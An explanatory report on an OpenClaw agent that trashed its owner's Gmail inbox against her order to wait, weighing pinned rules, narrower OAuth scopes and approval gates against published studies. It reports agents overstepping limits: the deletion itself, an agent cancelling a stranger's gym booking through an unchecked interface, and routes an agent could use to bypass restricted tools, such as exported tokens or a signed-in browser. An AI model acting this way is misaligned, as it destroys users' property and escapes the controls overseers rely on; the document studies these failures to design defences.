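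Claude Opus 5 complied in 78% of sessions when the rule was a direct order, 77% when the order came with a reason, 71% when the rule was a prohibition ("Never add or modify a Python function without...") and 64% when it began with "If". The wording mattered far more for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, which complied in 72% of sessions with the direct order and 17% with the prohibition. Two open-weight models on another harness almost never complied, whatever the wording, except that one reached 20% when given a reason.

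Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" is a prohibition with a condition attached, which combines the two wordings that did worst on Claude Opus 5. "Only list what you would delete" might have worked better. But Tsuchida and colleagues tried just one sentence in each style, and all four asked for the same trivial code comment. A model may well follow an instruction about somebody's mail more reliably than one about a comment, so the 64% to 78% range is a poor guide to how often it would delete email against instructions.

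Tsuchida and colleagues cite a more worrying result from earlier work by Yang, He and Zhou. Some open-source projects have rules under which an AI agent should decline to contribute. None of the four models in that evaluation ever complied, even when the researchers put the exact text of the rule in the prompt. The hardest instruction for an agent to follow seems to be one not to do its task, and Yue's order to wait was a mild version of that.

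#### Adding a policy can backfire

Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026), in *SOCpilot*, tested approval rules directly. They asked two models to propose a response to each of 200 real incidents from a financial institution's security team. The models could choose from five actions. Two of these, isolating a machine from the network and restoring a machine to service, needed approval. A plan broke the policy if it included either one without an approval for it in the case file.

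Adding the policy text to the prompt raised the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's plans that broke the policy from 36% to 87%, while GPT-5.2's share fell from 54% to 47%. The overall results barely changed when Barbieri and colleagues repeated the experiment three times, so the increase for Claude is probably not due to chance. They don't establish its cause. One guess is that the policy text suggested restoring a machine by repeatedly naming it, since most of the violations involved that action. A simple program that removed unapproved actions from the finished plans worked equally well for both models.

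But these models only proposed actions for a human analyst to review. A model that suggests restoring a machine and leaves the decision to a person has done what Yue wanted. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often agents act without approval. It does show that a company can't assume a policy will change every model's behavior in the intended direction, or that a prompt that worked with one supplier's model will work with another's.

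### The case for better prompting

The best argument for typed rules starts from Chen's own results. No model broke a rule that it had in full view, and violations appeared only when compaction removed the rule, so the harness should put it back. In what Chen calls pinning, the harness keeps a copy of each rule outside the compacted part of the session, adds the exact text again after every compaction, and checks that the rule is still there. Pinning returned the violation rate to 0% for all seven models. The pinned text averaged about 47 tokens, or 35 words, which is under half a percent of the session length at which harnesses usually compact.

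Agents remained useful when a rule was pinned. When Chen asked for things the rules allowed, such as an email to a colleague or a purchase under the limit, agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of the requests. Agents that had the rule somewhere in the session, but not pinned, completed 90%. Typed rules can also express wishes that no permission setting covers, so a company could reasonably ask why it should buy anything more elaborate.

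Pinning helps less where compaction is already good. Santos-Grueiro (2026) independently built a similar tool, called SafeContext, and found only small gains over a harness that cuts off old text. Much of that gain disappeared when SafeContext was compared with a better-structured form of compaction. Chen's drop from 30% to zero therefore looks like the favourable end of the range, though the two findings are compatible because Chen made compaction deliberately harsh. Chen also tried planting text to get rules dropped or overruled. Pinning protects only partly against this, but there is no sign that anyone did it to Yue.

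The harder objection is that Li and colleagues put their rules in the safest place and agents still caused harm in 7% to 33% of the runs on safety tasks, depending on the model and the harness. The rules themselves probably explain the difference from Chen's zero. Chen's were short and specific, and the forbidden request came as a single, obvious step, because the recipient was either outside the company or not. The rules on Li and colleagues' page were general, and the agent had to work out that an email was "work-related" or that a user deserved protection. Typed rules seem to hold well when a violation is easy to recognise and badly when recognising one takes judgement. That's a problem for the argument, because most of the wishes that only a typed rule can express require such judgement.

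### What OpenClaw restores

In the documentation for a mid-February release, about a week before Yue's posts, OpenClaw (2026) stated that compaction keeps recent messages intact. A rule the owner typed early in a long job would not be among them.

OpenClaw now has a form of pinning. A code change titled *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable* lets the owner list sections of AGENTS.md that the harness adds back after each compaction. The default sections are "Session Startup" and "Red Lines", and an empty list turns the feature off. As the title implies, the harness already restored some sections before the change. It is unclear whether the copy on Yue's Mac mini did so.

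The feature would not have preserved the rule she typed, because it restores text from a file and her order to wait existed only in the chat. Implexa, which publishes an OpenClaw add-on, writes in *openclaw memory resilience*, "If it's not written to a file, it doesn't exist after compaction." It says agents most often lose instructions because the owner gave them only in conversation. The quoted claim is slightly overstated, since a summary may keep the instruction, but an owner would be wise to act as if it were true.

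Another default setting suggests what the developers were worried about. OpenClaw adds guidance to the summarising step about retaining opaque identifiers, strings such as ID codes that a model can't reconstruct once it has lost them. If an agent forgets a message's ID, somebody notices straight away because the agent can't continue its work. Forgetting to ask permission doesn't interrupt the work, so it is easier to miss.

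### Would a better-placed rule have saved the inbox?

A written rule would probably have prevented the deletion, if Yue is right that compaction removed her instruction. If she had put "Never archive or delete mail until I have approved the list" under "Red Lines" in AGENTS.md, and her version of OpenClaw restored that section, the model would have had the rule after every compaction. It is also the kind of rule that held in Chen's tests, because any trash command without an approved list plainly breaks it. Her agent had already followed much the same instruction for weeks in the toy inbox.

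The most obvious of three reasons for doubt is that she may be wrong about the cause. If the model still had her instruction when it began deleting, a second copy in a file might have helped, but these experiments give little reason to rely on that.

The owner's rule, "until I tell you to", applies only until she says yes, whereas a ban on external email applies all the time. The model therefore needs both the rule and a correct record of whether she has said yes, and pinning protects only the rule. If an inaccurate summary had extended any permission she gave for her other accounts to this inbox, a model with the pinned rule might have gone ahead as though she had approved. Chen did not test any rule that a later message could switch off.

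The remaining problem is the length of the job. Chen's agents had one chance to break the rule in each session, while an agent clearing a large inbox has one with every command. If a model broke the rule independently on 1% of commands, it would break it at least once in about 40% of 50-command jobs. That estimate is too high, because a model that has just asked for approval twenty times has its own example to follow. But a rate that looks negligible in a single-step test can still be too high for a long job, particularly when one command can trash hundreds of messages.

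None of these doubts seems strong enough to change the "probably" for one person on one evening. Writing the line would have taken Yue a minute, and anyone who runs OpenClaw on their own mail should write it.

The same evidence is much less reassuring for a company. Chen repeated the main comparison with more episodes on five of the models, and pinned rules again held every time, but the margin of error allows for a failure rate of up to 1.4%. At 5,000 runs a day, that would mean 70 failures a day. A researcher would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to be reasonably confident that the true rate was below one in a thousand, and would have to start again whenever the company changed the model.

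## Would narrower access have prevented the deletion?

Read-only access to the real inbox would have prevented the deletion, because Gmail would have rejected every request to trash or archive a message. A company that relies on this limit doesn't need thousands of test runs whenever it changes the model, because Gmail enforces the limit independently of the model.

Yue probably wanted the agent to clear out the mail once she had approved its list. A read-only agent can't do that, and the access it would need is also enough to cause the accident.

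### How an agent gets into a mailbox

An agent like Yue's uses an application that its owner authorises through OAuth, a standard that lets people give software limited access to their accounts without sharing a password. The January documentation for gog (gogcli, 2026) describes the steps. The owner registers an application with Google, saves its details on the computer and runs a command that opens a browser page. Google shows the access requested on that page, and the owner agrees. Google then issues a token, a secret string that gog uses in place of a password. By default, gog saves the token in the computer's keychain, the operating system's password store.

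When a service issues a token, it fixes the token's access scope, which is the set of operations the token allows. Gmail checks each request against the scope and rejects anything outside it. *OAuth scopes for email explained*, from Nylas, a company that sells email software, says that "a read-only token can't send, even if your code tries." Nothing Yue or the model typed later could have widened the scope, because somebody would have had to go back to Google's consent page and agree to more access.

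### What each scope allows

Google lists more than a dozen scopes for Gmail. Three of them matter most here:

| Scope | Read messages | Archive | Move to trash | Delete messages permanently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Modify | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

According to Google's *Method*, the reference page for the trash request, a token needs modify or full access to move a message to the trash. EmailEngine's *Gmail API Scopes Reference* lists moving mail among the things a read-only token doesn't allow, so such a token can't archive messages either. Only full access allows permanent deletion, as Nylas notes in a guide to deleting mail in bulk.

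Yue's agent described its actions as trashing and archiving. Read-only access would have blocked both. Withholding only permanent deletion, as modify access does, would not have kept her mail in the inbox, because the agent could still have trashed and archived it.

The modify scope lets a program move messages to the trash, because that counts as modifying them. An older version of Google's *Gmail API*, a technical description of the service, summarises the scope as "View and modify but not delete your email", so an owner who read it could reasonably expect protection from this accident. Google's current wording is more careful and rules out only "immediate, permanent deletion" of messages and threads. A program with modify access can still permanently delete drafts and labels.

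In January, gog requested full access to Gmail by default, along with permission to change basic settings. If Yue accepted the default, her agent could have deleted the mail permanently. No public evidence shows which scope her token had. If mail went to the trash, the token must have had at least the "modify" scope.

It is also unclear which command moved the messages, because Willison's transcription includes a search and the agent's notes but not the command itself. The January documentation lists no trash command for Gmail. It does list a command for changing labels, which could have moved the messages because Gmail treats the trash as a label. It also lists "batch delete", which gogcli's later documentation describes as permanent deletion. The notes and the apology both mention trashing, so the agent more likely changed labels. But if it used "batch delete" on some of the messages, a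 modify token would have prevented their deletion. Clearing an inbox doesn't require permanent deletion, so there was no good reason to give the agent full access.

### What gog offered then and offers now

Yue could have chosen read-only access at the time by including one extra word in the command that added the account. gog's *Changelog* lists a --readonly option for authorising accounts, added on 10 January, six weeks before the run. With this option, gog requests a read-only token, and Google then refuses any attempt to change something. gog stores a token for each account, so Yue could have restricted the real inbox without changing the agent's access to her other accounts.

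Google can combine a new grant of access with earlier ones, and gog's requests enabled this, so an owner who first gave gog full access to an inbox and later tried to narrow it could have ended up with a broad token anyway. The release notes for *0.12.0*, the first version after the incident, list a fix. Yue seems to have only just added her real inbox, so she would probably have avoided the problem.

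The February version also had limits inside gog. Since December, destructive commands had required an extra word, --force, when nobody was at the keyboard to confirm them. Since mid-January, gog had also had an option, --enable-commands, that restricted it to a list of permitted commands. Neither was much of an obstacle to an agent that wrote its own commands, because it could add --force and leave out --enable-commands.

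Yue's case prompted a stronger proposal. The day after her posts, a programmer using the name drewburchfield submitted *feat* (2026), a code change that called the incident "the cautionary tale" and proposed building copies of gog with chosen commands missing. Peter Steinberger, who started both gog and OpenClaw, closed the proposal in May after adding his own version. His version builds a "safety profile" into the program when somebody compiles it, and the program checks every command against the profile before contacting Google. No option or settings file can switch the check off.

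gog's *Safety Profiles* describes a ready-made profile called "agent-safe", which allows reading, drafting, labelling and archiving but blocks sending and deleting. This is close to what Yue needed, because a message archived by mistake is still in the account. Anyone using it to protect an inbox should first test whether the labelling commands can apply the trash label, since that would undo the protection.

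The defaults have improved less. In the September release, gogcli requests modify access by default instead of full access. Someone who installs it today and accepts the default is safe from permanent deletion but can still lose a whole inbox to the trash, as Yue did. The narrower options have also improved. Since August, an owner has been able to authorise gog to read and send mail without letting it change the mailbox. According to gogcli's own description, a --readonly setting for individual runs stops gog from sending any request that would change something.

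### Limits in the tool and limits at the mail service

A limit inside gog applies only to requests that go through that copy of gog. Yue's agent could run any command through exec, so it wasn't confined to one program.

Even if she had installed the "agent-safe" copy, the agent could have run an ordinary copy of gog already on the machine, or downloaded one. drewburchfield's proposal kept the restricted copy's credentials in a separate folder, partly for this reason, but Steinberger left that feature out. gog has also had a command for exporting stored tokens since its first release. With an exported token, the agent could have sent requests straight to Gmail, which cannot check whether a profile in another program prohibits them.

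An agent can take a route that nobody intended even without hostile instructions. In August Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent that had been using an Australian gym's booking website for its owner. It had found that the site's programming interface didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this on the person at the top of the waiting list, and the cancellation went through. The agent told its owner, "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already." A check on the gym's server would have stopped the agent, which could cancel other people's reservations even though the website showed ordinary customers no button for doing so.

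There is no sign that Yue's agent tried to get around any restrictions. A refusal from gog would probably have been enough to prevent an accident like hers, especially since the error message would have put a fresh reminder in the model's context window. But that depends on how the model reacts to being refused. With a read-only token, its reaction doesn't matter, because Gmail would reject the deletion however the agent wrote the command.

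A read-only token prevents deletion only if the agent can't reach a broader token, a saved password or a browser that is already signed in. A list of OpenClaw's tools that Willison published in February includes a web browser the agent can operate. If the browser on the Mac mini was signed in to Yue's Gmail, the agent could have deleted mail through the Gmail website without using gog. It might also have been able to open Google's consent page and approve broader access on her behalf.

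### What a read-only agent can't do

If Yue's task had ended with the suggestions, least privilege would have meant read-only access. But "don't action until I tell you to" implies that Yue meant to have the agent act eventually, and it needed modify access to do the whole job. Greyling and others are right to recommend least privilege, but the principle doesn't settle how to handle a task that becomes destructive only halfway through.

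A read-only agent would have given her a list of suggested deletions to work through by hand. This is quick when the suggestions follow a pattern, such as every newsletter from before 2025, because the agent can write a Gmail search that the owner pastes in, and she can then check the results and trash them together. But the work is tedious when the agent has judged several hundred messages one at a time, which is the kind of work people want an agent for.

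The agent would also lose other useful abilities, such as labeling messages "suggested for deletion" and saving draft replies. Google's scopes offer few options in between. drewburchfield points out that no scope allows drafting without also allowing sending. There is also no scope that allows archiving but not trashing, which would have suited Yue best.

Limits like these create pressure to loosen them. An agent that is denied an action may report that it lacks permission and ask for wider access, and Yue might well have agreed after weeks of good results in the toy inbox.

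gog's developers give conflicting advice about this. The instructions that gog provides for agents tell them to preserve broad access when renewing an existing authorisation, and to enforce safety through options on each command, "not by under-scoping durable user auth". *Safety Profiles*, from the same project, recommends the narrowest practical scopes, with a profile as an additional guard. The first policy is more convenient, since a person usually has to visit the consent page every time a narrow token falls short. For an agent that can run any command, though, the second is clearly better.

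### Letting the agent act after approval

There are several ways to get the approved mail deleted without giving the agent modify access to the inbox.

#### A second credential

Yue could have given the agent a read-only token and kept a modify token where the agent couldn't reach it, such as on another computer or in a separate user account on the Mac mini. The agent would list messages to move, and once she approved the list, a short program with the modify token would move only those messages. The program would accept message IDs but not instructions, so a model that had lost track of its task couldn't instruct it to clear the rest of the inbox.

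Since version 0.12.0, gog has also accepted a temporary access token with a command, which it uses instead of the stored one. An owner could use this to give the agent modify access for one session, but this arrangement is weaker because, until the token expires, the agent can trash any message in the account, including those the owner decided to keep.

A separate program fits Yue's case better than the other remedies. It preserves the workflow she wanted and limits the damage to messages she has seen on a list. It takes some technical skill to set up, however, and she would still have to read the list. (OpenClaw can also hold individual commands until a person approves them, which is a different control.)

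#### An account for the agent

An agent can have its own email address, to which the owner forwards mail, so that it can delete only copies. This setup works well for an agent that handles incoming invoices or travel bookings. It would not have helped Yue clear an old inbox, because the originals would have stayed there.

Gmail also lets one account manage another's mailbox, which Google calls delegation. Delegation would give the agent's account access to the old mail, but it would also let the agent delete that mail.

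A separate account has more to offer a company, because it avoids the trouble with logs and revocation that shared credentials cause.

#### An intermediary

An intermediary is a service that sits between the agent and the mailbox. It holds the broad token, and the agent gets a credential that works only with the intermediary. The service can then enforce limits that Google's scopes don't offer, such as letting an agent archive a message but not trash it.

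Clam is one such service, for Gmail only. Foroudian (2026), in *Clam AI email access control*, says the owner sets separate rules for what each agent may read, draft, send, forward or delete. Clam logs every attempt, including blocked ones, and can require approval for deletions. The basic plan costs $2.99 a month for one mailbox and one agent. The $6.99 plan allows several agents and includes the approval controls and audit logs. Foroudian's account closely follows the product's feature list and doesn't report any testing. It also doesn't mention archiving, so someone with Yue's needs should first check whether Clam can control it.

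The owner writes Clam's rules in plain English, like the typed rule, but Clam translates them into fixed rules in advance. The translation could be wrong, but the owner can test it by asking the agent to delete a worthless message. A long session won't change the result, though it might if the rule were only an instruction in the model's context window.

Letting another company into the mailbox is a bigger drawback than the subscription fee. Foroudian says Clam doesn't store the text of emails, but Clam needs access to them to sort them. The owner also has to revoke any Gmail token the agent already has. Otherwise the agent can bypass Clam as easily as it could bypass a restricted copy of gog.

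People who would rather not involve another company can run something similar themselves. They can set up gog as a server that gives an agent specific tools, such as mail search, instead of a command line. The server is read-only unless the owner allows more. This is a real improvement only if the agent has no other way to reach the stored token. If the server runs under a user account that the agent's commands can't read, gog's limits are nearly as hard to bypass as Gmail's. If it shares an account with an agent that has exec, its limits are about as strong as those of the restricted copy.

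SecureAuth's *Google Workspace* describes a commercial intermediary for companies that applies a policy rule to each mail, calendar and document tool and records every call. The intermediary may itself have broad access to every employee's mailbox, which would make it an attractive target for intruders.

### What an administrator can impose

Yue had to make these choices herself, while she was adding an account and wanted it to work. In a company that uses Google Workspace, the business version of Gmail and Google's other services, an administrator can make some of them for everyone.

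Administrators can give each outside application one of four settings, which Google calls Trusted, Limited, Specific Google data and Blocked. They can also restrict the high-risk Gmail scopes, so that employees can't authorise an application that requests any of those scopes unless the administrator has specifically trusted it. An employee who followed gog's standard instructions would then be refused a token. A company that bans such agents from its mail can enforce the ban this way, at least for access through Google's scopes.

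Allowing agents to read mail but not delete it takes more care. Google puts the read-only, modify and full scopes in the same "restricted" category, so that category doesn't separate reading from deleting. The "Specific Google data" setting can, because it lets the administrator name the scopes an application may request. Because gog has each owner register a separate application with Google, an administrator would probably want to register one for the whole company, approve it for read-only access and block the rest.

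Google has added similar controls for agents that run within Workspace. An administrator can allow each agent full access to Google data, allow only named scopes or block access. In May, Google announced a page that gathers such settings in one place (*Securely manage AI and agent access to Workspace data*, 2026). Workspace Studio, Google's tool for building automated flows, goes further by running each action in a flow with only the permissions that action needs. An OpenClaw agent on somebody's Mac mini isn't one of Google's own agents, so the settings for outside applications would apply to it.

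Administrators can also use a service account, a Google identity that belongs to software rather than a person. The administrator lists the scopes the account may use, and Google refuses everything else. This would enforce read-only access, but a service account of this kind can act as any user in the company. If its key were on the agent's machine, the agent couldn't delete anyone's mail but could read everyone's, which makes this a poor option for a single employee's inbox.

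None of these settings helps much once employees need agents that tidy their mail as well as read it. The administrator then has to approve modify access, and Gmail will accept a request from any of those agents to trash a message, whether or not the company keeps an approved list. Like Yue, the company then needs a second credential or an intermediary, but for thousands of mailboxes.

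## Would an approval gate have held the deletions?

An approval gate would have held the deletions if the agent had no way to reach the mailbox without going through it. In February, OpenClaw already offered a gate for the commands its agents run, but its default configuration bypassed it.

An approval gate is an enforced control that holds a tool call until an authorised person or system releases it. Unlike read-only access, it still lets the agent delete mail once the owner agrees. Yue gave the agent the same rule as an instruction, "don't action until I tell you to", but an instruction can only influence which tool calls the model proposes, while a gate controls whether a proposed call runs.

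### How a gate works

For a mailbox, the process would look like this:

1. The model proposes a tool call, such as a command that moves 20 messages to the trash.
2. Before anything runs, ordinary software compares the call with a fixed set of rules and classifies it.
3. If the call only searches or reads, it runs at once and the model gets the results.
4. If the call would trash, archive or send something, the software stores it and shows the owner what it would do. It should treat any call it can't classify in the same way, because an unnecessary request costs a few seconds and a missed deletion costs mail.
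5. The owner presses a button, or types a command that the harness itself recognises. The software then runs the stored call or discards it.

The last step works only if the signal comes from outside the model's text. If the model could release a call by reporting that the owner had agreed, a false line in a summary, such as "the user approved the clean-up", would release every deletion, and the gate would be no better than a typed rule. OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* describes a stricter arrangement for agents making lasting changes to OpenClaw's own setup. When such a change needs approval, a person has to use an approval card or reply with a command containing the request's ID, and typing "yes" in the chat has no effect.

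An approval gate avoids one possible weakness of pinned rules because it keeps the record of the owner's approval in software, where compaction can't alter it.

### Yue's commands at the gate

The first command in Willison's transcription, `gog gmail search 'in:inbox' --max 20 -a`, only reads, so an approval gate would have let it through. The gate would have held the commands annotated "Nuclear option" and "Get ALL remaining old stuff and nuke it". Yue could then have spent as long as she liked asking the agent what it was doing, because a held command does not run unless the owner approves it.

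An approval gate would have held these commands only if the software recognised them as deletions. It couldn't rely on the model's notes, which are only comments. This agent described its work as nuking the inbox, but another might have written "tidy up" above the same command.

A rule that looks for particular command names is easy to write, but an agent can easily bypass it by accident. Several of the agent's commands began by setting a variable called ACCT to an email address, so a rule that checked only the start of a command could have missed what followed. The note "Keep looping until we clear everything old" suggests a loop, which might have searched for old messages, stored their IDs and passed them to gog in batches. The word "trash" might have appeared only as a label, or not at all if the loop used gog's batch delete. The agent could also have written the loop to a file called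 `cleanup.sh` and run `bash cleanup.sh`, a command that contains nothing about mail.

It is safer to list the commands that may run and hold everything else for approval. Loops and scripts are then held because they aren't on the list. But the list has to be narrow, because an entry for "gog" alone allows everything gog can do.

Li and colleagues' experiment suggests that a list of permitted commands may achieve little. They say the OpenClaw harness in their tests denied shell commands by default, except for six on an allowlist, and that approvals for exceptions expired after 30 minutes. Agents running on this harness still did harm in many runs. The agents reached the imitation Gmail through command-line programs, so whatever allowed them to do their work presumably also allowed the harmful requests.

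### A check at the mail operation

The gate would be more reliable in the program that sends requests to Gmail. An agent can write a deletion in many ways, but each has to end in one of a few operations on a message: adding the trash label, removing the inbox label (which archives it) or deleting it permanently. The gate can check for these operations without analyzing the code that produced them. If a script tries to trash 500 messages one by one, the gate holds the first request.

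The agent must not have another credential that can change the mailbox, or it can bypass this gate, just as it could bypass a restricted copy of gog. The gate also has to group its requests, because nobody wants to approve 500 messages separately. It could collect the proposed deletions into one list and, once the owner approves it, allow changes only to those message IDs. This is close to the arrangement with a second credential, and it shows the owner the actual messages. A gate on shell commands would have shown Yue a search for mail older than 15 February, leaving her to work out which messages it covered.

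### OpenClaw's settings in February

*Exec Tool*, the documentation for OpenClaw's command-running tool, described separate settings for where a command ran and whether it needed approval. By default, commands were supposed to run in a sandbox, an environment walled off from the rest of the computer. But sandboxing was also off by default, so commands ran directly on the "gateway host", the machine running OpenClaw, and needed no approval.

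The same page gave the default approval setting as "on-miss", which means asking about any command that isn't on the allowlist. That setting took effect only if the owner had explicitly told OpenClaw to run commands on the gateway host or had enabled sandboxing. This was easy to misread, and an owner who saw the default could reasonably conclude that a gate was on.

The possible settings were already in OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* as it stood on 21 February, two days before Yue's posts. Nobody outside knows which ones she used. For an agent that reached Gmail through gog, they would have worked roughly as follows:

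| Setting | Searches | Commands that trash mail |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults unchanged | Run | Run |
| Gateway, everything allowed, never ask | Run | Run |
| Gateway, gog on the allowlist, ask about the rest | Run | Run if every program in the command is on the list |
| Gateway, gog not on the allowlist, ask about the rest | Wait | Wait |
| Gateway, always ask | Wait | Wait |
| Gateway, everything denied | Refused | Refused |

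The screenshots show commands running while Yue objected to them, so one of the first three rows probably applied. Unchanged defaults are the simplest explanation.

The settings in the third row would have given her some protection by luck. OpenClaw rejected a chained command unless every part of it was on the allowlist, and it didn't support redirection (sending a command's output to a file). The agent's longer commands may well have failed that test and triggered a request for approval, but a plain gog command that trashed a batch of messages would have passed.

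No row lets searches through and holds deletions, because gog does both and the February allowlist matched only a program's location on the disk, not the words after the program's name. An owner with some technical skill could have worked around this by writing a small program that only ran gog's search, and putting that on the list instead of gog.

Without such a workaround, the gate would have been tiresome. If the inbox held 5,000 messages and each search returned 20, the agent would need 250 approvals just to read it. Anyone in that position would be tempted to put gog on the list, and from then on the gate would release deletions too. (Whether people read such requests at all is a separate problem.)

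OpenClaw also had a setting for approval requests that couldn't reach a screen where somebody could answer them. It could deny the command, check the allowlist or let the command run. This setting might have decided the outcome, because Yue was on her phone, away from the Mac mini. By June, OpenClaw denied the command by default.

### What has changed since

OpenClaw's optional approval gate is much better than it was, but it is still off by default. In April, OpenClaw made running commands on the gateway host without prompts the default and named this "YOLO mode". According to OpenClaw's September page *The trust boundary*, a new installation still runs commands there without asking, and sandboxing is still off. Someone who installs OpenClaw today and keeps the default settings is in the first row of the table.

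The developers have since fixed the February flaw. According to a later edition of OpenClaw's *Exec tool*, if the owner explicitly asks for a sandbox and none is available, the command now fails instead of running on the host without approval.

They also added a way to allow some of a program's commands and hold others, which Yue would have needed. By June, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* let an owner restrict an allowlist entry to particular arguments, the words that follow a program's name. An entry for gog could cover only commands beginning `gmail search`, so searches would run and anything else would wait for approval. The owner has to remove any broader entry for gog, because OpenClaw would otherwise fall back to it. Another setting requires approval for code written directly into a command, such as `python -c` followed by a program, even when Python is on the allowlist.

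Scripts are harder to control. When a command runs a script, OpenClaw tries to tie the approval to that file and refuses to run it if the file changes before execution. OpenClaw calls this "best-effort", since a script can load other code. OpenClaw's August release, *v2026.8.1*, tied reusable approvals to exact arguments and required a person's approval for commands inside opaque wrappers. It also let owners answer requests from an iPhone, an Android phone or an Apple Watch, which would have suited someone in Yue's position.

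By July, OpenClaw's *Permission modes* had combined the older settings into five named modes, including one that sends unlisted commands to an automated reviewer before a person. Since the August release, owners have also been able to choose a mode for a single session. "Ask me" is closest to Yue's instruction. "Read only" concerns files and refuses all shell commands, so an agent that relied on gog couldn't read the mail to suggest deletions.

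### A test on airline bookings

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured how software checks affect an agent whose tools accept forbidden requests. They used a benchmark in which the agent handles customer service for an airline and another model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy that covers, among other things, which bookings it may cancel. The cancellation tool doesn't enforce that policy and will cancel any existing booking. Gmail similarly let Yue's agent trash any message in the account, whether or not she had approved the deletion.

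The first test ran OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024, five times on each of 50 tasks. It succeeded in 29.6% of runs. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had returned an error, so an operator reading the log would have found nothing to flag.

Reddy and colleagues then added four checks that ran before any change to the database. One examined the fare, timing, insurance and flight status of a booking before the agent could cancel it. The others dealt with baggage, the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent hadn't read. Each was a few lines of ordinary code that allowed the call or rejected it with a reason.

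The success rate rose to 42.0%. In a repeat with 15 new runs per task, it rose by almost the same amount, from 30.8% to 43.1%. In the original runs, the agent succeeded 31 more times with checks than without, and 25 of those 31 extra successes came from the 26 tasks where a check had rejected something. The checks also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it completed in all five runs from 8% to 26%.

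In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 handled it correctly in 16 of 16 runs with the checks, and in at most one of 16 without them. The check used the booking record, so the customer's false information made no difference.

These checks refused calls and never asked a person, so this isn't a direct test of an approval gate. Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether a more forceful prompt would have produced the same gain. They also wrote the checks for the policy behind the tasks they tested on, which may have inflated the results. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same checks, but they ran that test only once, and the margin of error for the improvement extends almost to zero.

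In their audit of the individual checks, the cancellation check was right all 161 times it blocked something. The baggage check was right only 2 of 42 times, and the other 40 times it blocked changes that the agent should have made. A faulty approval gate does less harm, because a person can release a call that it wrongly holds. But if one of the audited checks crashed, the software let the call through. A gate protecting a mailbox should hold the call if its check crashes.

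#### Tools that enforce their own rules

The checks did not improve success in a retail version of the benchmark, where the tools already reject forbidden requests. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, which could be chance. Much of the drop came from one faulty check that blocked corrected requests the tool would have accepted. In a separate benchmark, where bad calls usually return an error, a simple check blocked nothing in 200 tasks.

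An approval gate on email deletions is worth building if the agent has modify access, but redundant if its token is read-only.

### Warnings, blocks and unfinished work

A check can respond to a forbidden call in more than one way. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) compared three settings on procedures where the order of steps matters. The tasks needed 2 to 50 calls to artificial arithmetic tools. They ran seven models 360 times in each setting and scored each run from 0 to 1 by the weighted share of the procedure's rules the agent followed.

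In the first setting, nothing intervened. In the second, called block-and-warn, the software blocked a forbidden call and returned a warning, but let the call through if the model repeated it exactly. In the third, called soft-block, the software ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

Block-and-warn improved the scores of five models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 0.60 to 0.87 and Gemma-4-31B from 0.79 to 0.96, while two models that already scored well got slightly worse. The accuracy of final answers rose by about two percentage points on average, so the interruptions didn't generally stop agents from finishing. Soft-block was less successful and left three models with lower scores than they had with no enforcement, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which fell from 0.60 to 0.53.

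Yet soft-block would have been the better choice for Yue. Under block-and-warn, a model can get a trash command through by sending it twice. Models rarely did so in this experiment, but a control against deletion shouldn't depend on that. Soft-block also scored low partly because an agent whose run ends early misses its remaining steps. Ending Yue's run after three attempts to trash mail would have left her list unfinished but her inbox intact.

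An agent that keeps running after a refusal may make no progress. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, GPT-4o-mini kept getting the same rejection and failed all five runs. In Yue's case, an agent that had lost her instruction might likewise have proposed one deletion after another. Her mail would have been safe, but her phone would have filled with approval requests. A refusal that included a clear reason, such as "send the owner a list first", would give the model the missing instruction again and show it how to continue.

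Stopping an agent partway through connected steps can do damage. If a company's agent has cancelled a customer's order and a gate then blocks the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. Stopping an inbox cleanup halfway only leaves the inbox untidy, with half its old mail in the trash. Elkoussy and Perez raise this problem but don't test it, since nothing in their artificial tasks needed undoing. The company should put the gate before the cancellation and ask for approval of both steps together.

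## Do people read what they approve, and can a second model decide instead?

An approval gate would have saved Yue's mail only if she had refused the deletions it held for her. People who get a lot of approval requests tend to stop reading them, which security researchers call approval fatigue, and some switch the gate off. This is the main objection to approval gates. In response, OpenAI and Anthropic both now offer a second model to answer the requests instead.

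### Approving without reading

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This is weak evidence that they don't read the requests, because most commands an agent proposes are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. Their settings are stronger evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed, and about half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Many of those rules allow anything run through a language such as Python, and so allow almost everything.

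Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have read requests less carefully than Yue would have read one about her own mail. The fall from 17% to 5% may also overstate the effect of fatigue, since people who click quickly get through more requests. Anthropic has an interest in the result, too, because it supports a feature the company sells. Still, the objection would stand even if the true figure were several times higher than 13.6%.

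*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including some reports of weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions were approved automatically, often because the user had turned on a mode that skips the requests. In 31, the request told the user too little. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but authorises whatever code is in the file. Some reports fall into both groups. People publish the failures that annoy them most, so these counts can't show how often approval fails. Failures in the harness contributed to 218 reports, about twice as many as problems with the user's review.

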